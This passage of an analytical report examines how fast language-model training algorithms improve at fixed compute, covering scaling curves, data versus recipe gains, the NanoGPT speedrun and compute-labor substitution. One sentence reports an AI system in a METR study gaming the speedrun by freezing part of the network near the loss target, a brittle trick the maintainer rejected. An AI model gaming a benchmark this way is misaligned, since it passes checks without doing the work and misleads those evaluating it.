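Algorithms seem to improve faster when developers scale up compute faster. Compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the same calculation gives an improvement of 57 to 87% a year. The choice of trend line also affects the estimated level of frontier compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the 2023 frontier at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP because they follow notable models in general, and they point out that compute for each year's best model has grown faster. GPT-4 used about 1,500 times their 2023 figure. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's gain over the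 LSTM would be another 8 to 17 times larger at that scale, with no change to the algorithm.

Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter, is that software improves about tenfold a year, counting data and post-training. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so that rate implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and different forms of attention and positional encoding, but Ho doubts that such changes could account for so large a gain. Apparent progress of the kind described above would explain part of the gap, because DeepSeek-V3 was trained with far more compute than GPT-2, and better data would explain part of the rest.

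Ho also gives a reason not to rely too much on scale-dependence. He observes that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little. Scale-dependence can't explain this, because the gap between two fixed curves widens only when compute grows. He thinks better data is the more likely cause. But his observation is about capabilities, so it provides little direct evidence about pretraining loss.

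### Progress compared with what?

The rate of apparent progress also depends on the old algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series improves by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but the same series improves by 0% a year when measured against a dense Transformer. The second rate is zero because they assume that a mixture of experts saves the same factor of two in compute at every scale.

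MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the paper, says in its summary of the first version that the same progress can appear exponential relative to one baseline and zero relative to another. This goes further than the usual warning that a trend may not continue, because accurate measurements against the LSTM could show rapid growth indefinitely even if nobody found a way to improve on the models already in use.

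The zero, however, follows from the assumption of a constant twofold gain. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain from mixtures grows as compute to the power 0.10. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the series would appear to improve by about 15% a year against a dense Transformer, again without any new invention.

A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post about the paper, also questions the size of the gain. The commenter reads a January 2025 study as showing that a mixture reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3 when one-eighth of it is active, and by a factor of 6 when 1/32 is active, and that the best amount of text per active parameter rises by the same factor. Studies that train a mixture and a dense model on the same number of tokens per active parameter therefore give the mixture too little text and understate its savings. If that reading is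 right, moving from the first design to the second doubles the gain without more compute, so at least some of the progress since the dense Transformer would remain at a fixed compute budget.

The Kaplan rule is an even stranger reference point, because the gain from correcting it first shrinks and then grows as compute increases. The formula in the first version's appendix gives a factor of 2.6 at $10^{16}$ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at $10^{19}$ and 3.4 at $10^{22}$.

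| Reference algorithm | Yearly growth of the measured gain when compute grows 4.1-fold |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 63% in the paper, 48 to 73% from the rounded curves |
| Transformer under the Kaplan rule | Negative below $10^{19}$ FLOP, about 50% at $10^{22}$ |
| Dense Transformer, if mixtures always save a factor of 2 | 0% |
| Dense Transformer, with Tian and colleagues' formula | 15% |

By the same formula, correcting the Kaplan rule saves only about 7% of the compute at $10^{18}$ FLOP. If compute budgets had stopped growing at that level, this correction, one of the best-known discoveries of the period, would have made almost no difference to loss.

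### The total gain at a fixed budget

Tillman, writing for Forethought in August 2026, compares the paper's reconstruction with one that keeps compute fixed. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rises 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP, it rises 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Tillman concludes that holding compute fixed roughly halves the speed of algorithmic progress, and adds that a different fixed budget would give a different speed.

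Both numbers are based on an earlier version of the paper, which puts the 2025 frontier at $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule contributes a factor of 846, and correcting the division of compute contributes a factor of nearly ten. The current version stops at 2023 and gives a smaller total even for that year.

The halving is also more favorable to constant-compute progress than it looks, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. The scale-independent improvements in the first version give a 2.6-fold gain, and the corrected division of compute adds only 7% at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Together they give about 2.8-fold, and the Transformer accounts for the remaining factor of about 55. Without the Transformer, efficiency at this budget would have doubled about once every five years.

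That slower rate is probably an underestimate. If mixtures save a factor of 2.9 at this scale instead of 2, the doubling time falls to about four years. Better data could shorten it further. Gundlach and colleagues cite a gain of up to threefold from data, but exclude it from their totals because they consider the estimates highly uncertain. Including the full threefold gain would bring the doubling time to a little over two years. A single average of 13 months therefore describes neither the jump in 2017 nor the years after it.

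The starting date has a similar effect. The reference algorithm is an LSTM that researchers could have built in 2012, but Tillman's period begins in 2017, just before the Transformer appeared. Starting the period in 2012 instead gives doubling times of about 11 and 21 months for the same two gains.

The current version of the paper gives a lower total gain for a smaller budget, roughly 20-fold at $10^{16}$ FLOP. The next table compares the four totals, with doubling times calculated from the gain and the length of each period.

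| Version of the paper | Period | Training compute | Total gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, as Tillman reports it | 2017–2025 | Growing to $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 21,400 | 7 months |
| Earlier, as Tillman reports it | 2017–2025 | Fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP | 155 | 13 months |
| Current | 2012–2023 | Growing to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 3,360 | 11 months |
| Current | 2012–2023 | Fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP | About 20 | 31 months |

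The two fixed-budget totals, 20 and 155, are closer than they seem. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute, so a total of 20 at $10^{16}$ FLOP would become about 70 to 120 at $10^{18}$. That is still somewhat below 155, as expected from the smaller difference in slope in the current version.

The first version also mentions a 20-fold gain, but at $10^{18}$ FLOP, where Tillman has 155-fold. The current version puts it at $10^{16}$, which fits the curves much better. With a twofold gain from mixtures, the rounded coefficients give a total gain of 14- to 30-fold at $10^{16}$ FLOP and 50- to 180-fold at $10^{18}$. Neither total includes data or tokenizers, so neither can be compared directly with the 76-fold total for small models, which does.

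A 20-fold gain is modest by the standards of computing. The first version of the paper compares it with Moore's law, the tendency of chip performance to double about every two years, or grow 32-fold in a decade. By that comparison, a developer who stayed with very small models would have gained more from better hardware than from better algorithms. MIT FutureTech's summary describes progress for small models as several orders of magnitude smaller than people had thought. The 20-fold total is about three orders of magnitude smaller than the historical estimate of 22,000-fold, and the 155-fold total is about two orders smaller.

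Those ratios make the effect on loss seem larger than it is. A 20-fold gain removes about 18% of the LSTM's reducible loss, roughly as much as 20 times the compute would. A 155-fold gain removes about 29%, and the full 3,360-fold gain removes about 42%. Because the LSTM's loss falls so slowly as compute grows, a compute-equivalent gain more than a hundred times larger only slightly more than doubles the proportional fall in loss.

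## What progress appears when experimenters fix the budget?

The 20-fold and 155-fold totals come from combining curves that researchers fitted to small runs, and they exclude gains from better training text. A more direct approach is to train small models with the training methods and text of different years, using the same compute for each. Patel and Han (2026), writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, did this for 2019 to 2025.

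### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

For each year, the experimenters chose one published training recipe (an architecture with its optimizer, learning-rate schedule and other settings) and one public text corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

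Patel and Han trained models at five budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. At each budget they varied the model size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. All runs used GPT-2's tokenizer and sequences of 2,048 tokens.

Loss isn't a fair way to rank the corpora in such an experiment. A model does best on text that resembles its training text, so a shared test text would favor the corpus most similar to it. Testing each model on held-out text from its own corpus would be no fairer, since a model could get a low loss just because its corpus was repetitive and therefore easy to predict. Patel and Han therefore used held-out loss only to find the best split for each combination of recipe and corpus. To compare the combinations, they used OLMES, a score that combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

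They then calculated how much less compute the 2025 versions needed to match the score that the 2019 versions reached with $10^{19}$ FLOP.

| What changes between 2019 and 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 |

Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from models, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about 1.9 times as much as models.

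The joint gain is surprisingly low. The separate gains multiply to 44, but a joint gain of 1.57 a year compounds to only about 15 over six years, or 20 at the upper end of the error bar (1.65 a year). Patel and Han say they measured the joint figure directly instead of multiplying, yet they also conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. If that were true of compute savings, the joint gain would be close to 44.

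Patel and Han's evidence for independence is a regression on the OLMES scores of all 49 combinations at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. It adds one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus, and it explains 88% of the variance. This is a weak test, as their own gains show. With 2019 as the baseline, the gains are 1 for no change, 3.7 for the new recipe, 12 for the new corpus and 15 for both. An additive fit to the logarithms of these four numbers explains 94% of their variance, even though the joint gain is a third of the product of the two separate gains. Patel and Han also trained only one model per combination for their regression, so they can't tell how much of the 12% it leaves unexplained is interaction and how much is noise.

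If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pair, a developer who has already switched to the 2025 corpus gets only a further factor of 1.25 from six years of better recipes. Alternatively, the recipe's gain may depend on compute. With the new corpus, a model needs less than $10^{18}$ FLOP to reach the reference score, and OLMo-2's recipe may help less there than at $10^{19}$. In either case, multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 overstates the progress, much as multiplying the separate gains did in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

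### Would larger runs give the same answer?

Patel and Han expect better recipes to matter more in larger runs. As models, text lengths and clusters of processors grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, but these problems barely arise in a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP. Patel and Han argue that much model research was valuable mainly because it let runs grow larger before hitting these limits.

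They also expect better text to matter less for large models, partly because strict filtering would force a large run to repeat the same text. Poor text also does more harm to a small model, which has less spare capacity. They add that developers train frontier models far past the compute-optimal point, by a factor of up to 100, which makes a small, highly filtered corpus even less suitable.

The size of the corpora could have the opposite effect. At 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ FLOP can train a model with about 290 million parameters on just under 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition. With 100 times the compute, the same ratio requires 58 billion tokens, and the model would need more than six passes through OpenWebText. The 2019 corpus would then be at a greater disadvantage, so the gain from data could grow with compute even if filtering became less useful.

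The error bars understate the uncertainty in the recipe gains. Patel and Han tuned mainly the learning rate, and they warn that other settings could change the results. The gains also depend on which recipe and corpus represent each year.

At the joint rate of 1.57 a year, efficiency doubles about every 18 months. Tillman calculated 13 months at $10^{18}$ FLOP, for a period that included the switch to the Transformer. But the joint rate is based on test scores, and the corpus gain depends especially on the choice of tests. The Pile, a corpus that includes patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse than OpenWebText on OLMES. Patel and Han suggest that such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile would presumably have done better than OpenWebText on a test of predicting patents. The recipe gain of 3.7 is therefore the more useful number for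 the fall in pretraining loss.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had proposed almost the same experiment in an earlier blog post. He argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. He suggested using training recipes from 2022 and 2025 to train models on text from each year, with compute fixed, and expected most of the gain to come from the text.

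His main example is Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Meta's older Llama 2, yet it performs vastly better. He also points to Phi, a series of models that improved a great deal at a fixed size and compute, and to two data-labeling companies that each earn roughly $1 billion in revenue, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he can tell. He acknowledges that his case rests on experience, not detailed evidence. The comparison with Llama 2 is also a poor guide to progress at constant compute, because Qwen3's training set is larger as well as better.

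Millidge defines high-quality data as data close to the tasks that developers care about or, more cynically, close to the benchmarks. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He thinks Llama 2 probably predicts obscure forum posts from 2008 and internet spam better than Qwen3 does. If so, the data that made Qwen3 better at tests may have left its loss on ordinary web text unchanged or even raised it. Millidge could then be right about capabilities even if data explains little of the fall in pretraining loss.

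This distinction also weakens the objection that better data seems to have contributed little, since Gundlach and colleagues explained all but a factor of 6.5 of the historical 22,000-fold gain without it. The explained and historical gains both measure progress in loss, so they put no limit on data's contribution to test scores.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines attempts by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, to reproduce GPT-2 with modern text. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, with fewer than 30 billion tokens, compared with the 100 billion he estimates for the original. For the smallest GPT-2, he needed fewer than 10 billion. This looks like a three- to fourfold reduction in tokens for the large model and about a tenfold reduction for the small one.

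However, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times and probably didn't choose the best amount of text for the model's size. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, saved only a factor of 2 to 4. He concludes that how developers used their data mattered more than the data itself. Here, the amount of text and the number of passes count as part of the algorithm, so some of the apparent data progress was algorithmic. He finds it more plausible that data explains most progress on specialized tests. His numbers are rough because estimates of how many times GPT-2 went through its text range from about 10 to 100.

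Better use of data can't explain the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured. They found the best split for each corpus, and their runs were short enough to need little or no repetition. Their result therefore supports Millidge on test scores, at least in small models.

### A race to a fixed loss

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan founded in 2024, isolates the training method by keeping the text the same. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss on held-out web text is at most 3.28 nats, and the fastest run holds the record. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), they may change almost anything except the stream of text. Models in the main track have about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2.

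| Date | Training time (minutes) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 |
| June 2024 | 31.4 | Rotary encodings and a tuned learning rate |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.03 | Faster attention over longer texts |
| January 2025 | 2.99 | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | The 77th record |
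| June 2026 | 1.29 | Changes found by an AI system |

Recursive claims the latest time, 77.5 seconds, in its own *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which gives the previous record as 79.7 seconds. The 77.5-second run is 35 times as fast as the first run.

The record fell 15-fold in the first eight months and only 2.3-fold in the next 17. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records and found that the early ones came mostly from adopting published research. Muon was the only invention among the first 20, while a third of the later records introduced new ideas. Techniques that contestants imported unchanged gave a 6.7-fold speedup, those they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and new inventions gave 1.6-fold. Simple and moderately difficult ideas together account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup up to March 2026.

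Progress has slowed since the catching up ended, but it hasn't obviously become harder. In a July 2026 analysis, METR estimates that each 1% speedup since January 2025 took about 16 hours of human work, with no clear upward trend. The estimate relies on two contributors' memories and an AI model's guesses based on the code, and METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range.

### Less arithmetic or faster arithmetic?

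A contestant can finish sooner by doing less arithmetic or by doing the same arithmetic faster, but only the first counts as progress at constant training compute.

By Jordan's figures, the original run needed 10 billion tokens and 45 minutes, while the record in early 2025 needed 0.73 billion tokens and 3 minutes. The number of tokens fell 13.7-fold and the time 15-fold. If each token took about the same amount of arithmetic, faster execution contributed a factor of only 1.1. Gundlach used AI models to estimate the arithmetic in each record and also found a factor of about 1.1 over the whole contest.

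Engineering makes up a larger share of some recent progress. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists rough savings from changes during 2025. Machine-learning changes saved 19 seconds, and engineering, such as a faster attention program and loading data in the background, saved 9, or about a third of the total. Those 9 seconds were at most about a tenth of the running time, which is small next to the 15-fold speedup of the first eight months.

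The contest started from software that was already fast, so its results exclude earlier engineering gains. Gundlach compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2024 and estimates that faster execution brought a gain of a little over twofold, though he warns that the inputs could be off by a factor of four. According to METR, Whitfill estimates a total speedup of 707-fold on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2, while Gundlach estimates a 75-fold fall in cost. Despite this gap, both find that the arithmetic needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

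Another track of the contest avoids the problem by counting training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. Better optimization alone therefore reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 1.27.

### Which changes mattered?

Gundlach had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assign each record to the category that best described it. Architectural changes contributed most. They included new activation functions and skip connections, which carry information past some of the network's layers, but none replaced the Transformer. Gundlach calls the classification subjective because many records combine several kinds of change.

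He finds no speedrun improvement whose gain clearly grows with compute. Progress looks similar in the 124-million- and 350-million-parameter tracks, and slightly larger in the smaller models. An early test at a larger size also suggests that gains don't grow with scale. Jordan scaled the October 2024 method up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, while Karpathy's reproduction cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At that time, the small model trained about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline. The two ratios use different measures, so the difference may not mean much.

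Gundlach calculates a gain of a factor of 1.61 a year by spreading the reduction in arithmetic over the seven years since 2019, because the speedrun's baseline is close to the original GPT-2. He calls this suspiciously close to the 1.58 a year that he derives from the 155-fold total in an earlier version of the paper. The two rates cover different periods and improvements. The 155-fold total includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, whereas the speedrun begins with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the paper's experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain and the speedrun's rate gives 6.8-fold. Gundlach suggests that contestants may have tuned their methods too closely to the contest, but he also thinks it likely that the paper missed some improvements.

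The speedrun's rate is also well above the 1.24 a year that Patel and Han found for recipes. Developers wrote most of those recipes with larger models in mind, while speedrunners look for whatever works at one small size. Jordan expects some of their methods not to scale, such as a limit on how extreme the network's output scores can become. Anyone using the speedrun to predict frontier models' progress has to discount such methods, but they count fully in the constant-compute counterfactual, where developers could never train a larger model and would lose nothing by using methods that work only in small ones. The recipe comparison therefore probably underestimates how much progress was possible on a small budget.

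Some tricks barely improve the model even at that size. When METR let AI systems work on the speedrun, one saved time by freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The contest's maintainer judged the change too brittle to accept.

### From cheaper runs to lower loss

The speedrun measures how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed loss, but scaling curves can give a rough estimate of how far loss would fall on a fixed budget. If the new methods need 30 times less arithmetic and keep that advantage in longer runs, using them with the original budget is like having 30 times as much compute. Reducible loss would then fall by 27% with the Transformer exponent of 0.093 from Gundlach and colleagues, or by 46% with the exponent of 0.18 from Besiroglu and colleagues. Using the same two studies' estimates of irreducible loss, total loss would fall from 3.28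 nats by about 0.4 to 0.7 nats.

Another benchmark directly measures the loss reached on a fixed budget. In Karpathy's NanoChat autoresearch task, a small model trains for five minutes on one graphics processor, and the lowest loss wins. Loss is measured in bits per byte of text rather than per token. Recursive reports that its AI system started from a plain Transformer with AdamW and lowered the loss from 1.059 to 0.934, about 12%. Starting from an already optimized model, it reached 0.911. The company acknowledges that its system may have known published techniques, so the result shows what current methods can do in five minutes rather than what the system discovered. Because the budget is in minutes, faster execution can also lower the loss.

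### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

A comparison of two released models suggests that capabilities can improve without more training compute, though it was not a controlled experiment. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's final run took 2.79 million processor hours, while Meta's took 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, on more powerful chips.

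Josephson, who worked with Sanderson on *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, credits DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention, its mixture-of-experts design and its use of less precise arithmetic for some calculations. Less precise arithmetic mainly makes each operation faster, so it reduces processor hours without reducing FLOP. The mixture of experts could account for much of the rest, since Tian and colleagues' formula gives such models a sevenfold gain over dense ones at $10^{22}$ FLOP. Josephson considers DeepSeek's most important innovations compute-dependent. If he is right, the case is better evidence of progress at recent levels of compute than of what developers could have done with 2012 budgets.

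OpenAI's GPT-5 is a more recent example. Epoch AI says it likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. GPT-5 is still better at many difficult tasks, especially ones that need long reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the compute for either model, so nobody can calculate a reliable compute-equivalent gain.

Comparing the test scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, or of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, reveals little about pretraining loss, because post-training can raise scores without lowering that loss. GPT-5 could be more capable than GPT-4.5 and still have a higher pretraining loss. The losses of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 aren't directly comparable either, because the two models use different tokenizers and learned from different text.

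If either model also learned from a larger model's outputs (distillation), the total for its final run excludes the larger model's compute. A developer limited to an earlier compute budget would not have had that additional compute.

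## Would the same algorithms have been found without more compute?

Training a small model with 2025 methods shows what those methods can do on an old compute budget, but it assumes the methods have already been found. Researchers found them as their experiments grew, and a freeze on total compute would have limited those experiments too.

Researchers with more compute can run more experiments, which lets them try more ideas, repeat noisy results and tune each candidate properly. They can also run larger experiments, which make scale-dependent gains easier to see. With a fixed compute budget, they must choose between more experiments and larger ones. For example, $10^{21}$ FLOP is enough for a million trials of $10^{15}$ FLOP or a thousand trials of $10^{18}$ FLOP.

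### What a small experiment can miss

A new method has to beat a well-tuned baseline, which Forethought points out is easier at a scale where the method's advantage is large. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted show how much this could have mattered for the Transformer. If the first people to try one had trained it so badly that they wasted seven eighths of the compute, it would have beaten a well-tuned baseline only at scales where its compute advantage was more than eightfold. A mistake of that size is realistic, since the recommended dropout setting alone wasted about the same share of the LSTM's compute in those experiments.

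At $10^{15}$ FLOP, the badly trained Transformer would have a reducible loss of about 4.2 nats, compared with 3.9 for the LSTM, and most researchers would drop the idea. At $10^{18}$ FLOP, the same Transformer would have a loss of 2.2 nats, compared with 2.5 for the LSTM, which would need about five times the compute to match it.

Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Strict filtering of the training text seems to be one of them, since it eventually harms large runs. A laboratory that chose its filter based on small trials could end up with a worse large model.

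If compute never grows, though, that second kind of mistake does no damage, because a filter that helps only small runs is a real improvement when all runs are small. Overlooking a method that helps only large models would matter little too. For example, researchers tested multi-query attention in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a major concern, and Josephson notes that its benefits didn't show. It would matter more to miss methods that help small runs but are so hard to tune that nobody notices the benefit. The Transformer might have been one, since when trained well it already reduces the compute needed by a factor of about six to eight at $10^{15}$ FLOP.

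Nobody knows how large an experiment has to be to avoid such misses. Tom Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small trials, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown. An experiment on hundreds of H100 processors is small next to GPT-4's training run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, and it may be large enough to reveal most scale-dependent gains.

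The Kaplan rule for dividing compute between parameters and text fits both positions. Extrapolating from small runs produced the wrong rule, but the error came from avoidable choices such as the long warm-up, so more careful small experiments might have caught it.

### What the published experiments cost

The best record of how much compute discoveries took is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett went through the documentation of two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and of their predecessors, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers had used. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it and recorded the capacity of the hardware in operations per second.

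| Innovation | Year | Published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | $9.0 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Transformer | 2017 | $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ |
| AdamW | 2017 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| SwiGLU | 2020 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Rotary encodings | 2021 | $9.6 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Chinchilla's split between parameters and text | 2022 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
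| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ |

Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute, mostly because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently, which a few test steps are enough to check. Among the rest, compute per innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold a year, but computing performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more.

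These growth rates describe the compute researchers used, which may have risen simply because they had more of it. The rates are lower than the growth of the largest training runs, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts at four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Relative to those runs, the published experiments shrank by roughly 35 to 50% a year. This is some evidence that useful experiments don't have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, though Barnett leaves out most of the later work that confirmed each method at scale.

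He then found that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 processors. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

For pretraining loss, simply counting the innovations that took little compute to find is misleading. In Barnett's table, 18 of the 36 innovations took less than $10^{21}$ FLOP. But 16 of the 36 save time or memory or spread training across many chips, and most of these do little for the loss at a fixed number of operations. Only seven of the other 20 took less than $10^{21}$ FLOP: the Transformer, RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary encodings, AdamW and two methods for splitting text into tokens.

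One of those seven, the Transformer, accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. The Chinchilla correction took more compute to develop than the cap allows, but it saves only about 7% of the compute in a run of $10^{18}$ FLOP. A cap of $10^{21}$ FLOP on each innovation would therefore have preserved most of the algorithmic gain that a small model can use.

A freeze at an earlier date would be much more restrictive. Of the innovations that used a measurable amount of compute, the one that used the least took about $2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, twice the size of a notable training run in 2016. A laboratory that made final runs of $10^{18}$ FLOP and used nine times as much compute for experiments, about the proportion one estimate gives for OpenAI in 2024, would have had less than a quarter of the compute that the published Transformer experiments took.

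The laboratory might still have found the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measured its advantage at about $10^{15}$ FLOP, a 40,000th of the original experiments' compute, but they knew what they were looking for and had years of published advice on how to train it. Barnett describes his figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, since papers rarely report failed attempts. He doesn't consider them a lower bound on the compute needed, because researchers could probably have managed with less.

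His caps also apply to each innovation separately, whereas a freeze on total compute would limit all the research together, including work on the many ideas that failed. The catalogue is therefore more informative about the size of experiments than about their number.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

With less compute, researchers could think harder about which experiments to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this can make up for having less compute. They wanted to know whether automated researchers could speed up AI progress without more chips, but their model also applies to the past.

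Let $Q$ be the quality of the algorithms, $K$ the experiment compute and $H$ the amount of human research labor. Quality improves at the rate

$$\dot{Q} = \theta\, Q^{\phi}\, F(K,H)^{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant, $\phi$ describes whether earlier progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and $\lambda$ allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. $F$ combines compute and labor into a single quantity of research effort:

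$$F(K,H) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight $\gamma$ sets the importance of compute, and the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, sets how easily labor can replace it. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labor can make up for any shortage of compute. When $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either one caps research effort.

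Suppose compute and labor start at 1 and have equal weight, and the number of researchers then grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. Research effort grows 30-fold if $\sigma$ is 2 and 10-fold if $\sigma$ is 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it grows 1.98-fold, and even an infinite number of researchers could only double it.

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company will shift towards compute, and it will shift further the more easily one replaces the other. With $w$ for wages and $r$ for the price of compute, this gives

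$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

so $\sigma$ is the slope of a line through the data. Those data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in all.

The other specification replaces experiment compute, $K$, with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. This number is proportional to $K/T$, where $T$ is training compute. In this version, each experiment takes more compute as models grow, and the estimation equation has $\ln T$ as an extra term.

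| Data | $\sigma$ with experiment compute | $\sigma$ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors. The first specification makes compute and labor strong substitutes. The second gives a value close to zero, which would make them perfect complements, so that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. (A negative value is impossible in the model, but most of these are within the margin of error of zero.)

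The answers differ because they measure compute in different units. The price of a FLOP fell while wages rose, but the largest runs grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive even relative to wages. Companies kept putting more of their money into compute. Measured in FLOPs, this suggests that they readily substituted compute for labor as compute became cheaper, whereas measured in frontier-sized experiments, it suggests that they had no good alternative to compute even as it became more expensive.

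### Problems with the estimates

The strong substitution in the first specification is less solid than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call all their checks qualitatively similar. A different way of calculating compute prices lowers $\sigma$ to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value of 1. They also note that adding training compute to the regression completely changes the answer, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input.

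The second specification has a worse problem. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But if $K$ is always $T/3$, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and the left side of the equation becomes $\ln T - \ln H$ plus a constant. Because $\ln T$ is also on the right, the regression can only measure how the number of employees varies with relative prices once training compute is accounted for, which provides no independent information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

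The assumed ratio is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of the assumed one to three. An error of the same factor in every year wouldn't affect $\sigma$, because the constant would absorb it, but a ratio that changed over time would. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote this later paper with seven others, and it calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

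Even if a reliable estimate put $\sigma$ slightly below 1, adding labor could still speed up progress a lot. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a $\sigma$ of 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers speeds up progress about 30-fold before limited compute prevents any further speedup.

### What the model implies for the past

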